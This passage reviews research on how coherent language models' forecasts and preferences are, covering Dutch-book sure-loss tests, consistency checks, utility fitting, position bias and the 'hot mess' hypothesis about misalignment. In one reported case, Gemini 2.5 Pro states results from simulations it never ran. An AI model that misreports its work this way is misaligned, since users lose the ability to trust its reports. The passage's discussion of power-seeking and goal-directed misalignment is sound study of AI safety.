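Incoherence rose when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and asked about each separately, then about all 16 combinations of their bins. Including the combinations raised the rate by 0.0024. Part of this rise could come from having more events to bet on, so they also compared sets of eight events. Every set contained the four bins for one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events divided one bin according to what the other stock did, so their probabilities had to add up to that bin's. In the other sets, each joint event belonged to a different bin. The rate was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison using two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021.

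They then kept to the original 14 events and changed one feature of the query at a time, again with GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change to the query | Effect on the sure-loss rate |
|---|---|
| Add the share of past returns in each bin | Lower |
| Tell the model to count past returns in each bin, then apply judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
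| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two events together, neither containing the other | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

The first two rows fit the idea that the model was counting. It was more coherent when given the totals and less coherent when told to count. When it answered all 14 questions together, the remaining incoherence was about as much as rounding would produce.

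The experimenters also added an irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a comment that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which a self-described novice reported a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. Optimism about a stock might carry some information, but a coherent forecaster who learned something from it would adjust all 14 probabilities to match.

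Randomness does not seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency, and Andrews and Sarkar conclude the same. They asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, at a setting that lets answers vary, and 95 per cent of its answers were identical across all five passes. Averaging the five answers, which would cancel random errors, helped only modestly because the answers varied so little.

The reasoning leaves a gap for the remaining 5 per cent of questions, about 70 of the 1,400. If the model makes a slip in one pass out of five, averaging its answers dilutes the error but spreads it over every pass, so the average loss hardly changes. Calculating the loss only on questions whose answers never varied would show how much the other 70 or so contribute. The experiments on wording also cover only one model and one subject, and the ranking of the fifteen models might change if the questions were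 asked differently.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already found a link between coherence and accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which tested the models of that time with ten separate checks. One check was that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and another was that the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A equals the probability of both. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program instead tests every logical relation among the chosen events at once.

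Paleka and colleagues also measured violations differently, by the profit an opponent could guarantee by trading against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. Like the Kullback–Leibler distance, this measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 scores about 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 0.01 or more on 58 per cent of the negation checks built from questions on forecasting websites.

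The checks varied in how well they tracked accuracy. Across models, violations of the conditional-probability check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50 per cent to everything, so passing it is weak evidence of skill.

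Newer systems seldom fail such simple checks, according to *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a comparison of nine forecasting agents built on frontier models by FutureSearch, a company that develops such agents. FutureSearch also checks whether forecasts are plausible together. For example, an agent might give an 8 per cent chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7 per cent chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break no law of probability, but they imply an implausible 88 per cent chance that Russia would invade Austria if it invaded any such country. A reviewing model looks for problems like this and revises the forecasts. It changed the most consistent agent's forecasts by 0.96 percentage points per question and the least consistent agent's by 2.04. The agents' ranking by consistency correlated at 0.85 with their ranking by accuracy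 on 1,430 questions.

This is weaker evidence about coherence than it looks, because the reviewing model relies on its own sense of what is plausible. A well-informed reviewer will tend to move bad forecasts further than good ones, so some correlation would appear even if consistency contributed nothing. Accuracy scores have problems too. Paleka et al. (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information from after the forecast date can leak into a test in many ways. Several of the models Andrews and Sarkar tested had training data from after the dates they were forecasting, which may have improved the models' Brier scores. Leakage doesn't undermine the sure-loss rates, since a model that had memorised every outcome would be coherent.

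Making a forecaster's answers more consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, found consistent probabilities close to its answers, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency check used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Even on the same check, consistency wasn't guaranteed. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of a question, averaging neighbours gives about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which still differ by 0.1.

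The result on accuracy is compatible with the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent credences lowers the total penalty whatever happens, because that total covers all the related questions and the program returned only one answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.6 to its negation. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the total Brier penalty from 0.40 to 0.32, but raises the penalty on the first question from 0.04 to 0.16.

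FutureSearch found that its revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, although only four of the improvements were statistically significant. The less consistent agents tended to gain more. The revisions used a model's judgement as well as logic, so they don't show what logic alone would achieve. Training a model on the outcomes of forecasts can also make it more consistent. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues in which such training reduced a model's violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, even though it didn't target consistency.

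### Calibration without outcomes

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this normally requires knowing the outcomes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* works out how much one can prove about calibration from incoherence alone.

An incoherent forecaster can still be well calibrated. Suppose A happens half the time, and a forecaster gives A a probability of 1 whenever it is going to happen and 0 whenever it isn't, but always gives "not A" a probability of 0.5. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but each pair adds up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. A coherent forecaster can also be poorly calibrated, because its probabilities can be consistent with each other without matching how often the events happen.

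In other cases, incoherence does prove an error. If a forecaster always gives 0.8 to A and 0.8 to "not A", and A happens with frequency *f*, the average calibration error for the two questions is

(|0.8 − *f*| + |0.8 − (1 − *f*)|) / 2

This equals 0.3 for any *f* between 0.2 and 0.8, and is larger for any other *f*. The forecaster must therefore be off by at least 0.3 on average. But nobody can tell which answer is wrong without knowing the outcomes, since either could be exactly right.

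In the general method, a hypothetical bettor's stake on each question can depend only on the forecaster's answer to that question. The bettor's average profit, assuming the least favourable outcome every time, is a lower bound on the forecaster's average calibration error. A bound of zero means only that the test found no error. The paper applies this method to four systems that classify news articles and encyclopedia entries. Seven of the eight combinations of system and dataset qualified for the main test, and all seven gave positive bounds, from 0.029 to 0.194. These bounds were between about half and nine tenths of the calibration errors estimated with the correct labels.

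### Consistency over time

An agent that acts over a long period also needs its present forecasts to agree with those it expects, on average, to make later. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 60 per cent, but thinks Friday's satellite picture is equally likely to make it certain of rain or certain of a dry day. It then expects its Friday forecast to average 50 per cent, which is inconsistent with its present 60 per cent.

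An opponent can exploit the difference. Today the opponent sells the forecaster, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The opponent also buys from the forecaster, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the picture shows rain coming. On Friday the opponent buys back the rain ticket at the forecaster's new price. If the picture shows rain coming, that price is $1, and the forecaster owes $1 on the other ticket. If not, both amounts are zero. Either way, the forecaster loses 10 cents.

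Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, work out how much of a forecaster's wealth such trades can take. Let *P* be its current probability distribution for some quantity and *Q* the average of the distributions it expects to have after an update. The total variation distance *D* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any event, which is 0.1 in the rain example. If the trades can't commit the forecaster to more than it could pay, the largest share of its wealth that an opponent can be certain of taking is

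*D* / (1 + *D*)

In the example, the guaranteed loss is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent of the forecaster's wealth. The forecaster has paid out a net 10 cents and might owe another dollar, so it needs $1.10 to cover the first two trades, and it loses 10 cents of that. Even when *P* and *Q* have nothing in common and *D* is 1, the guaranteed loss is only half of its wealth.

To compare models, Reason and colleagues simulate many updates to each model's predictions, then divide the square of the average shift by the variance of the shifts. A coherent model scores zero because its predictions may shift a lot, but not in a predictable direction. They then tested approximate statistical models that choose which data to collect next. Several formulas for the value of new data are equivalent for a coherent model, but they often selected different data for every approximate model in the study. How much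 these disagreements worsened the results depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. An inconsistency can therefore change what an agent does without making the result much worse.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. With no new evidence, its average probabilities should have stayed the same, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Further training with a penalty for drift made the drift much smaller without reducing accuracy. Settling is necessary for this kind of coherence, but Kim and colleagues note that it isn't sufficient.

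How well a model updates on real evidence depends on how much calculation it can do. *From Prompts to Posteriors* used the game of Twenty Questions to compare models' probabilities for each animal with those implied by their own estimates of how likely each answer was. Without step-by-step reasoning, the two sets of probabilities soon diverged. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a harder task that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

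### Training against Dutch books

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports a small-scale test of Andrews's proposal to penalise sure losses during training, using open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before that training, the models were nearly coherent on most checks when all the questions had the same format, but much less coherent between formats. When a proposition appeared once as a yes-or-no question in Russian and once as a true-or-false question in English, the guaranteed profit from betting against the model averaged 0.15 per unit staked for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest.

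The first training experiment rewarded the smallest model for answering factual questions correctly and penalised it by the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against it. The median loss on a proposition and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model achieved this by sacrificing accuracy, and could no longer answer simple reasoning questions better than chance. In some failures it answered 0.5 to everything, and in others it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but wrong.

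A second experiment added a Brier penalty on propositions whose truth was known. A later comparison separated the effect of that penalty from that of the betting penalty.

| Training | Median loss, proposition and negation | Mean loss between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Correct answers and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Correct answers, Brier penalty and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

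The Brier penalty did not reduce disagreements between formats, so the reduction came from the betting penalty. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85 per cent with all three components and 83 per cent with training on correct answers alone. The models also became more coherent on chains of comparisons that the betting penalty had never covered.

The success of the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, is harder to interpret. Training removed its losses on negations, but one run in four collapsed. Even before training, the model gave almost everything a probability close to 0 or 1, which easily satisfies many consistency checks, so part of its apparent coherence was overconfidence. All the questions came from templates, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to ordinary conversation or to an agent's plans.

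### Answers and beliefs

The answers in these experiments give some evidence about whether the model has underlying beliefs. If GPT-OSS-120B had a fixed set of credences and reported them imperfectly, its answers should vary when a question is repeated and barely change when the prompt includes an irrelevant mention of coffee. Andrews and Sarkar found nearly the opposite. The model seems to use a largely repeatable procedure to produce a number for each prompt, and the numbers for different prompts are inconsistent with each other.

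*From Prompts to Posteriors* supports this interpretation by comparing answers given in separate chats with answers given in a single chat. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets of answers were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When the questions shared a chat, the figure fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The paper concludes that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation that all their chats share. Even the single-chat result may not reflect a belief, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.7 can answer coherently about the opposite event by subtracting 0.7 from 1.

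Training on text is one reason to expect a model's forecasts to change with the style of the prompt. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes a body of text by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. If the first author wrote 60 per cent of the formal passages and the second wrote 60 per cent of the casual ones, the best possible predictor of the text will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal prompt and 0.4 after a casual one. If the predictor trades at those probabilities, an opponent can buy a $1 ticket on the claim for 40 cents and sell it back for 60, making a sure 20 cents. Both answers are sound as predictions of the text, and they conflict only if we treat them as one agent's opinion about the claim. More data of the same kind would not remove the conflict.

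Some answers are consistent across formats. In the same paper, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median loss was 0.43 on questions about which of two mountains was higher. The model may therefore have something like stable beliefs on some subjects and not on others, a difference that a single sure-loss rate for the whole model would not show.

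An agent's coherence also depends on whether it can still see its earlier conclusions. An agent that keeps its notes in view may be coherent throughout a task, even if separate copies of the same model give conflicting forecasts. *From Prompts to Posteriors* recommends that AI systems doing scientific research carry an explicit record of their probabilities from one conversation to the next. A system could then keep its later answers consistent with that record, whether or not the underlying model has its own beliefs.

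Stated probabilities may also differ from those that guide action. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these did not fully explain the models' choices. The models in the Dutch book experiments placed no bets, so their losses are hypothetical and assume that they would act on the probabilities they stated.

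## Experiments on the consistency of model preferences

Researchers test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other because preferences, unlike forecasts, can't be checked against later events. Some also test whether those choices influence what the model does next. Much of this work responds to an influential result that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable.

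### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues showed models two descriptions of the state of the world and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), which reuses some of this material, counts 510 outcomes in 30 categories. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model to each language model's choices. They also tested whether the choices were transitive, whether they agreed with expected utility, and whether each model traded one good for another at consistent rates. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, made more coherent and more decisive choices.

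Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four lists of outcomes. One list was about saving different numbers of people of various religions, one about people of various countries, and one about animals of various species. The fourth contained political policies. A model typically made about 9,100 choices per list and saw each pair in both orders. Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5 per cent of the possible pairs, fitted utilities to choices from the rest, and used those utilities to predict choices on the 5 per cent. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and list. Within each religion, country or species, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

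Guessing would score 50%, so these scores are high. But many of the comparisons are easy, such as 60 humans against one cockroach, and the outcomes in the set-aside pairs also appeared in many of the other pairs, with the same wording. The test shows that one ranking summarises a model's choices within a list, but not that the ranking would stay the same if the options or the question changed.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

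Nothing follows from choices like these, since nobody receives the kayak. Wang and colleagues attached a consequence by having 20 models from ten developers name one of two tasks on the first line of a response and then do it. In one experiment the tasks were 200 questions of ten kinds, including requests for explanations and for relationship advice. Most came from the website Quora. In another they were 180 pieces of professional work from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. (To save money, the experimenters cut off each GDPval response after 300 tokens, but the models chose without knowing this.)

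The models shared many preferences. Nearly all of them most liked a group of 20 questions designed to elicit the kind of reflective essay that models write when they can choose any topic. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They also liked explaining concepts more than making ethical judgements, and in the GDPval experiment most preferred scientific and technical work to real estate work.

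In another experiment, models chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At equal output length, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, and this gap grew with capability.

Wang and colleagues call these preferences revealed rather than stated because the model has to do the task it chooses. The distinction is worth making, but they didn't include a matching condition in which models choose between the same tasks without doing them, so we can't tell whether the prospect of doing the work changed any choices.

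### Capability, cycles and position bias

Wang and colleagues measured capability by the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the company Artificial Analysis. On the Quora questions, the index had a correlation of −0.67 with the logarithm of the cycle rate, so more capable models tended to have fewer cycles. Six alternative measures, including the model's release date, gave correlations from −0.64 to −0.82. On the GDPval tasks, the same six gave weaker correlations, from −0.41 to −0.63.

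Some of these cycles arose because models favoured an option based on its position in the prompt. Between two equally attractive GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first by odds of 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. The direction of the bias could also change with the material, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which favoured the second Quora question but the first GDPval task. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases, equivalent on average to odds of about 1.8 to 1 on GDPval, compared with 11 to 1 for the others.

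Buchanan and Foster isolated models' bias toward one label by offering them two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would give each label half the probability. Most of the 12 models put nearly all the probability on one label, and only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B came close to an even split. The bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can decide the choice when they differ slightly in value.

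Wang and colleagues then removed every model with a strong position bias, meaning one that would choose its favoured position at least 76 per cent of the time when the options were equally attractive. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the GDPval tasks, the correlation was −0.25, which was also not significant.

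The GDPval trend may still be real. The filter removed seven models, including five of the eight least capable, which left less variation in capability. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.35.

Wang and colleagues regard the unfiltered results as more representative because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. This is reasonable if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model, since a trader who controls the order of the options could take advantage of a position bias. It is less helpful for predicting which outcomes the model will pursue, because position bias can produce cycles in a model that otherwise ranks tasks consistently.

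A model may also produce fewer cycles because its choices are firmer rather than because its ranking is more consistent, since wider gaps between its scores have the same effect as a lower temperature. Preferences did get stronger with capability, with a correlation of 0.51 on the Quora questions. We can't tell from the cycle rate alone how much of the trend comes from firmer choices and how much from more consistent rankings.

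### Making an option better

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by building "value ladders" from outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome. Human reviewers flagged flawed ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 screened the results for versions whose order was unclear, which left 100 ladders.

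Each of 16 model configurations then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, which should never fall as the outcome improves. A model fails if it chooses the original outcome over a statement in ten of 20 trials but the improved version over the same statement in only nine.

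On average, 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. The table gives the results for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
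| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, so the failures did not come from confusion about which version was better. A model could therefore prefer the improved outcome to the original, yet choose it less often than the original when each was compared with the same third statement.

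The test is strict, because a single fall in a curve counts as a failure. If falls were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, the average result would imply about an 8 per cent chance of a fall at each step. Seven different win rates in random order would pass once in 5,040 tries. Even the lowest score, 10.1 per cent for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only on text prediction, is far above that rate.

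In another respect the test is too lenient, because an agent can pass even if win rates stay flat as an outcome improves. If an agent always chose the first option, every version of the outcome would win exactly half its trials, and the agent would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, but its average win rates barely rose from the worst version to the best. It may seem consistent partly because it is insensitive to the improvements when it compares an outcome with an unrelated statement.

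Ajayi and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger models to score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, may make preferences more coherent. Reasoning substantially improved the score of every GPT-5.4 model, but in the other model families it led to smaller gains and one loss.

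The results also varied by subject. Among models with reasoning, the pass rate was 89 per cent for outcomes about life and species and 39 per cent for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think models may reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the first figure is based on four ladders and the second on three.

Two differences in method may explain why the ladder results seem to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved. First, Ajayi and colleagues deliberately left out outcomes that varied only in quantity, and it is easier to be consistent about 60 lives and one life than about several descriptions of a better economy. Second, fitting a utility function smooths over individual reversals, which the ladder test counts.

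### Changing the question or the menu

Ford and colleagues kept the options the same and changed the question. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. As in the earlier flight example, they asked the models how much the person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room, and also asked them to compare two priced offers directly. They then checked whether the two sets of answers agreed.

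The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers. The averages from the two methods differed by more than chance would explain in 41.7 to 87.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, the two methods reliably favoured opposite offers. A booking program could therefore recommend a different flight depending on which question its designer asked.

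| Model | Comparisons with a reliable disagreement | Comparisons with a reliable reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

These percentages don't rank the models by consistency, because a disagreement is easier to detect when a model's repeated answers vary little. Qwen had the fewest reliable disagreements, but on hotels its answers were the furthest from any single utility function, with a typical error of 44.9 per cent of the price. For flights and apartments, the errors were between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent for all six models.

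The models' answers were also more consistent when the kind of question stayed the same. Ford and colleagues compared a direct judgement about two offers with the sum of judgements along a path through an intermediate offer. The two results often differed, but usually by less than when the kind of question changed, and reversals were rare. All these answers are estimates of what a described person wants, so they are evidence about how models represent preferences, not about what the models themselves prefer. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people may be just as inconsistent.

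Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between portfolios by answering with a single letter. They described each portfolio by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, a measure of risk. After they corrected for position bias, every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. The models were also close to transitive. When two comparisons implied an answer to a third, the third agreed in 85.7 per cent of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 95.7 per cent for every other model, compared with 50 per cent for random choice.

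The experimenters then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two. In a random utility model with fixed scores, this should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster's index is 1 if the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the change grows. The models' average scores on this index ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 on a single comparison would mean the odds had changed about fifteenfold.

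The index partly reflects how decisive the models are, because it depends on the absolute change in a model's internal scores. The same improvement in a portfolio moved Gemma's internal scores almost 40 times as much as Llama's, so Gemma can have a much worse index even if the extra option disturbs both models' preferences by a similar proportion. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is more stable than their intensity, so an irrelevant option matters mainly when a choice is close.

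All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Under the fitted utility functions, Qwen3-8B would prefer a portfolio with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 35 per cent to one with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, while Ministral 3 8B would prefer the safer one. Neither choice is incoherent. Buchanan and Foster could also train a model to adopt a chosen level of risk aversion.

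### Whether one ranking plus noise is enough

Inconsistent choices might still come from a single ranking plus a lot of noise. Chawla and colleagues tested this with seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit (a dilemma from the Moral Machine project), which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four versions of the prompt.

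In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single ranking with equal noise could explain. The violations remained when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately, so position bias and wording changes did not fully explain them. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

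Conflicting values can't explain all these violations, because some occurred on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgements about city populations fitted a mixture of rankings. The ranking with the most weight placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, placed it third. The model appears to have had conflicting information about Denver, and comparisons involving it violated transitivity more than twice as often as average.

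Newer and larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen 3.6 35B was almost perfectly consistent about populations, with an excess violation of 0.0002 compared with 0.030 for the older Qwen 2.5 14B. On the car dilemmas, however, it was less consistent than the older model, with an excess of 0.086 compared with 0.039. A model that knows the populations of cities will rank them consistently for that reason alone, but the question of whom a car should hit has no factual answer that a model could know.

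A mixture of rankings isn't a complete explanation either. On the car dilemmas, a single ranking best fit Gemma 4 31B's choices, but those choices still violated transitivity by 0.033 more than noise would produce. Chawla and colleagues also note that they can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise correlated between items.

Their result is compatible with the good fits in *Utility Engineering*. Those fits allow a different amount of noise for each outcome, which can explain some of the violations. Unequal noise can't explain the cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's usual choices, because a Thurstone model always predicts that the option with the higher average value will be chosen more often. But a ranking can be wrong about some triples and still predict more than nine choices in ten.

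### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if it won. The task was to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

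The judges picked a winner in 3,865 of 8,400 comparisons and declared the rest ties. The table shows the share of decided comparisons that the first-named version won, averaged over models and tasks.

| Comparison | Share won by the first-named version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome against a standard offer to fund care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
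| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main comparison runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A direct appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better and the judges could detect it. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

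The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, which is evidence that they did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid helping, so the drop in quality may reflect that training rather than a general tendency to weigh consequences.

The appeal for effort isn't an ideal comparison for an incentive either, because it is an instruction, and a model can follow one without wanting anything that depends on the result. The sponsor's offer tests something closer to wanting, since nobody tells the model to write better for the sake of a particular outcome. The appeal also made the technical reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer reports.

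The experiment is unusually relevant to instrumental convergence because writing well was a means to an outcome that the model had ranked highly. An agent that maximised its fitted utilities across all its actions would have written well if it believed the offer. The models might have treated the offer as fiction or acted on preferences that the rankings didn't capture. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the strongest models of the time because of the cost. Still, for the models they tested, the utility function predicted choices very well but did not predict effort.

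### How the findings can all hold

A model might rank apartments by size when asked what a tenant would pay, but by how short the commute is when asked to compare two offers. Its answers to each kind of question would be transitive, and a utility function fitted to either set would predict every unseen answer of the same kind. The two rankings would still conflict whenever the larger apartment had the longer commute. Neither ranking would necessarily affect how well the model writes an advertisement for the apartment.

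The ladder experiment shows that real models' choices can be both predictable and inconsistent, even within a single set of answers. Knowing how far an outcome had been improved helped to predict unseen choices on about 95 per cent of the ladders, although about 40 per cent of the curves fell at some point as the outcome improved. This is possible because a general trend is enough for good predictions, whereas a consistency test also detects exceptions to the trend.

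Whether more capable models are more coherent also depends on the test. More capable models show fewer cycles when they repeatedly make one kind of choice, partly because they choose more firmly and often have weaker position biases. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders show no such trend with model size. A model can get better at applying one method of comparing options without using that method everywhere.

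Preferences affect behaviour most clearly when the choice is itself the action. For example, a model that picks the shorter list of Roman numerals does less work. Zhou and Ackerman report a similar division in a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, where models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore help to predict what an agent will recommend, decline or start on, even if they are of little use for predicting how hard it will work towards an outcome it ranks highly in its choices.

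## Experiments on variation between repeated runs

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices averages over many answers, so it shows little about how the model's behaviour varies when it repeats a task. Several groups have measured this variation directly, mostly by comparing a model's mistakes across attempts. An AI that fails the same way every time may be pursuing a goal nobody intended, which is the case the argument about power-seeking describes, but one that fails differently each time may have no such goal.

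### The hot mess hypothesis

In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. An agent is coherent in this sense if one fixed, consistent set of goals explains its behaviour, a looser standard than the axioms of expected utility. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein also observed that when language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal. He argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a constraint that is harder to satisfy in more complex systems.

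He tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people, one of whom had also supplied a list, then ranked these entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

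The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein presents the survey only as a pilot. He notes that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. The instructions also combined three questions: whether the entity seems to optimise a fixed utility function, whether its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and whether it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of the follow-up study, suggested that entities with simple goals would score better on the first two questions. A thermostat would then be rated more coherent than Google, even if Google pursues its many goals skilfully.

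A less coherent agent can still be more powerful. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent has 30.

### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' judgements with measurements. A model's bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and its variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The average error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

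error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model scores 0 if it makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its average answer is correct, so that all its error comes from variation between runs.

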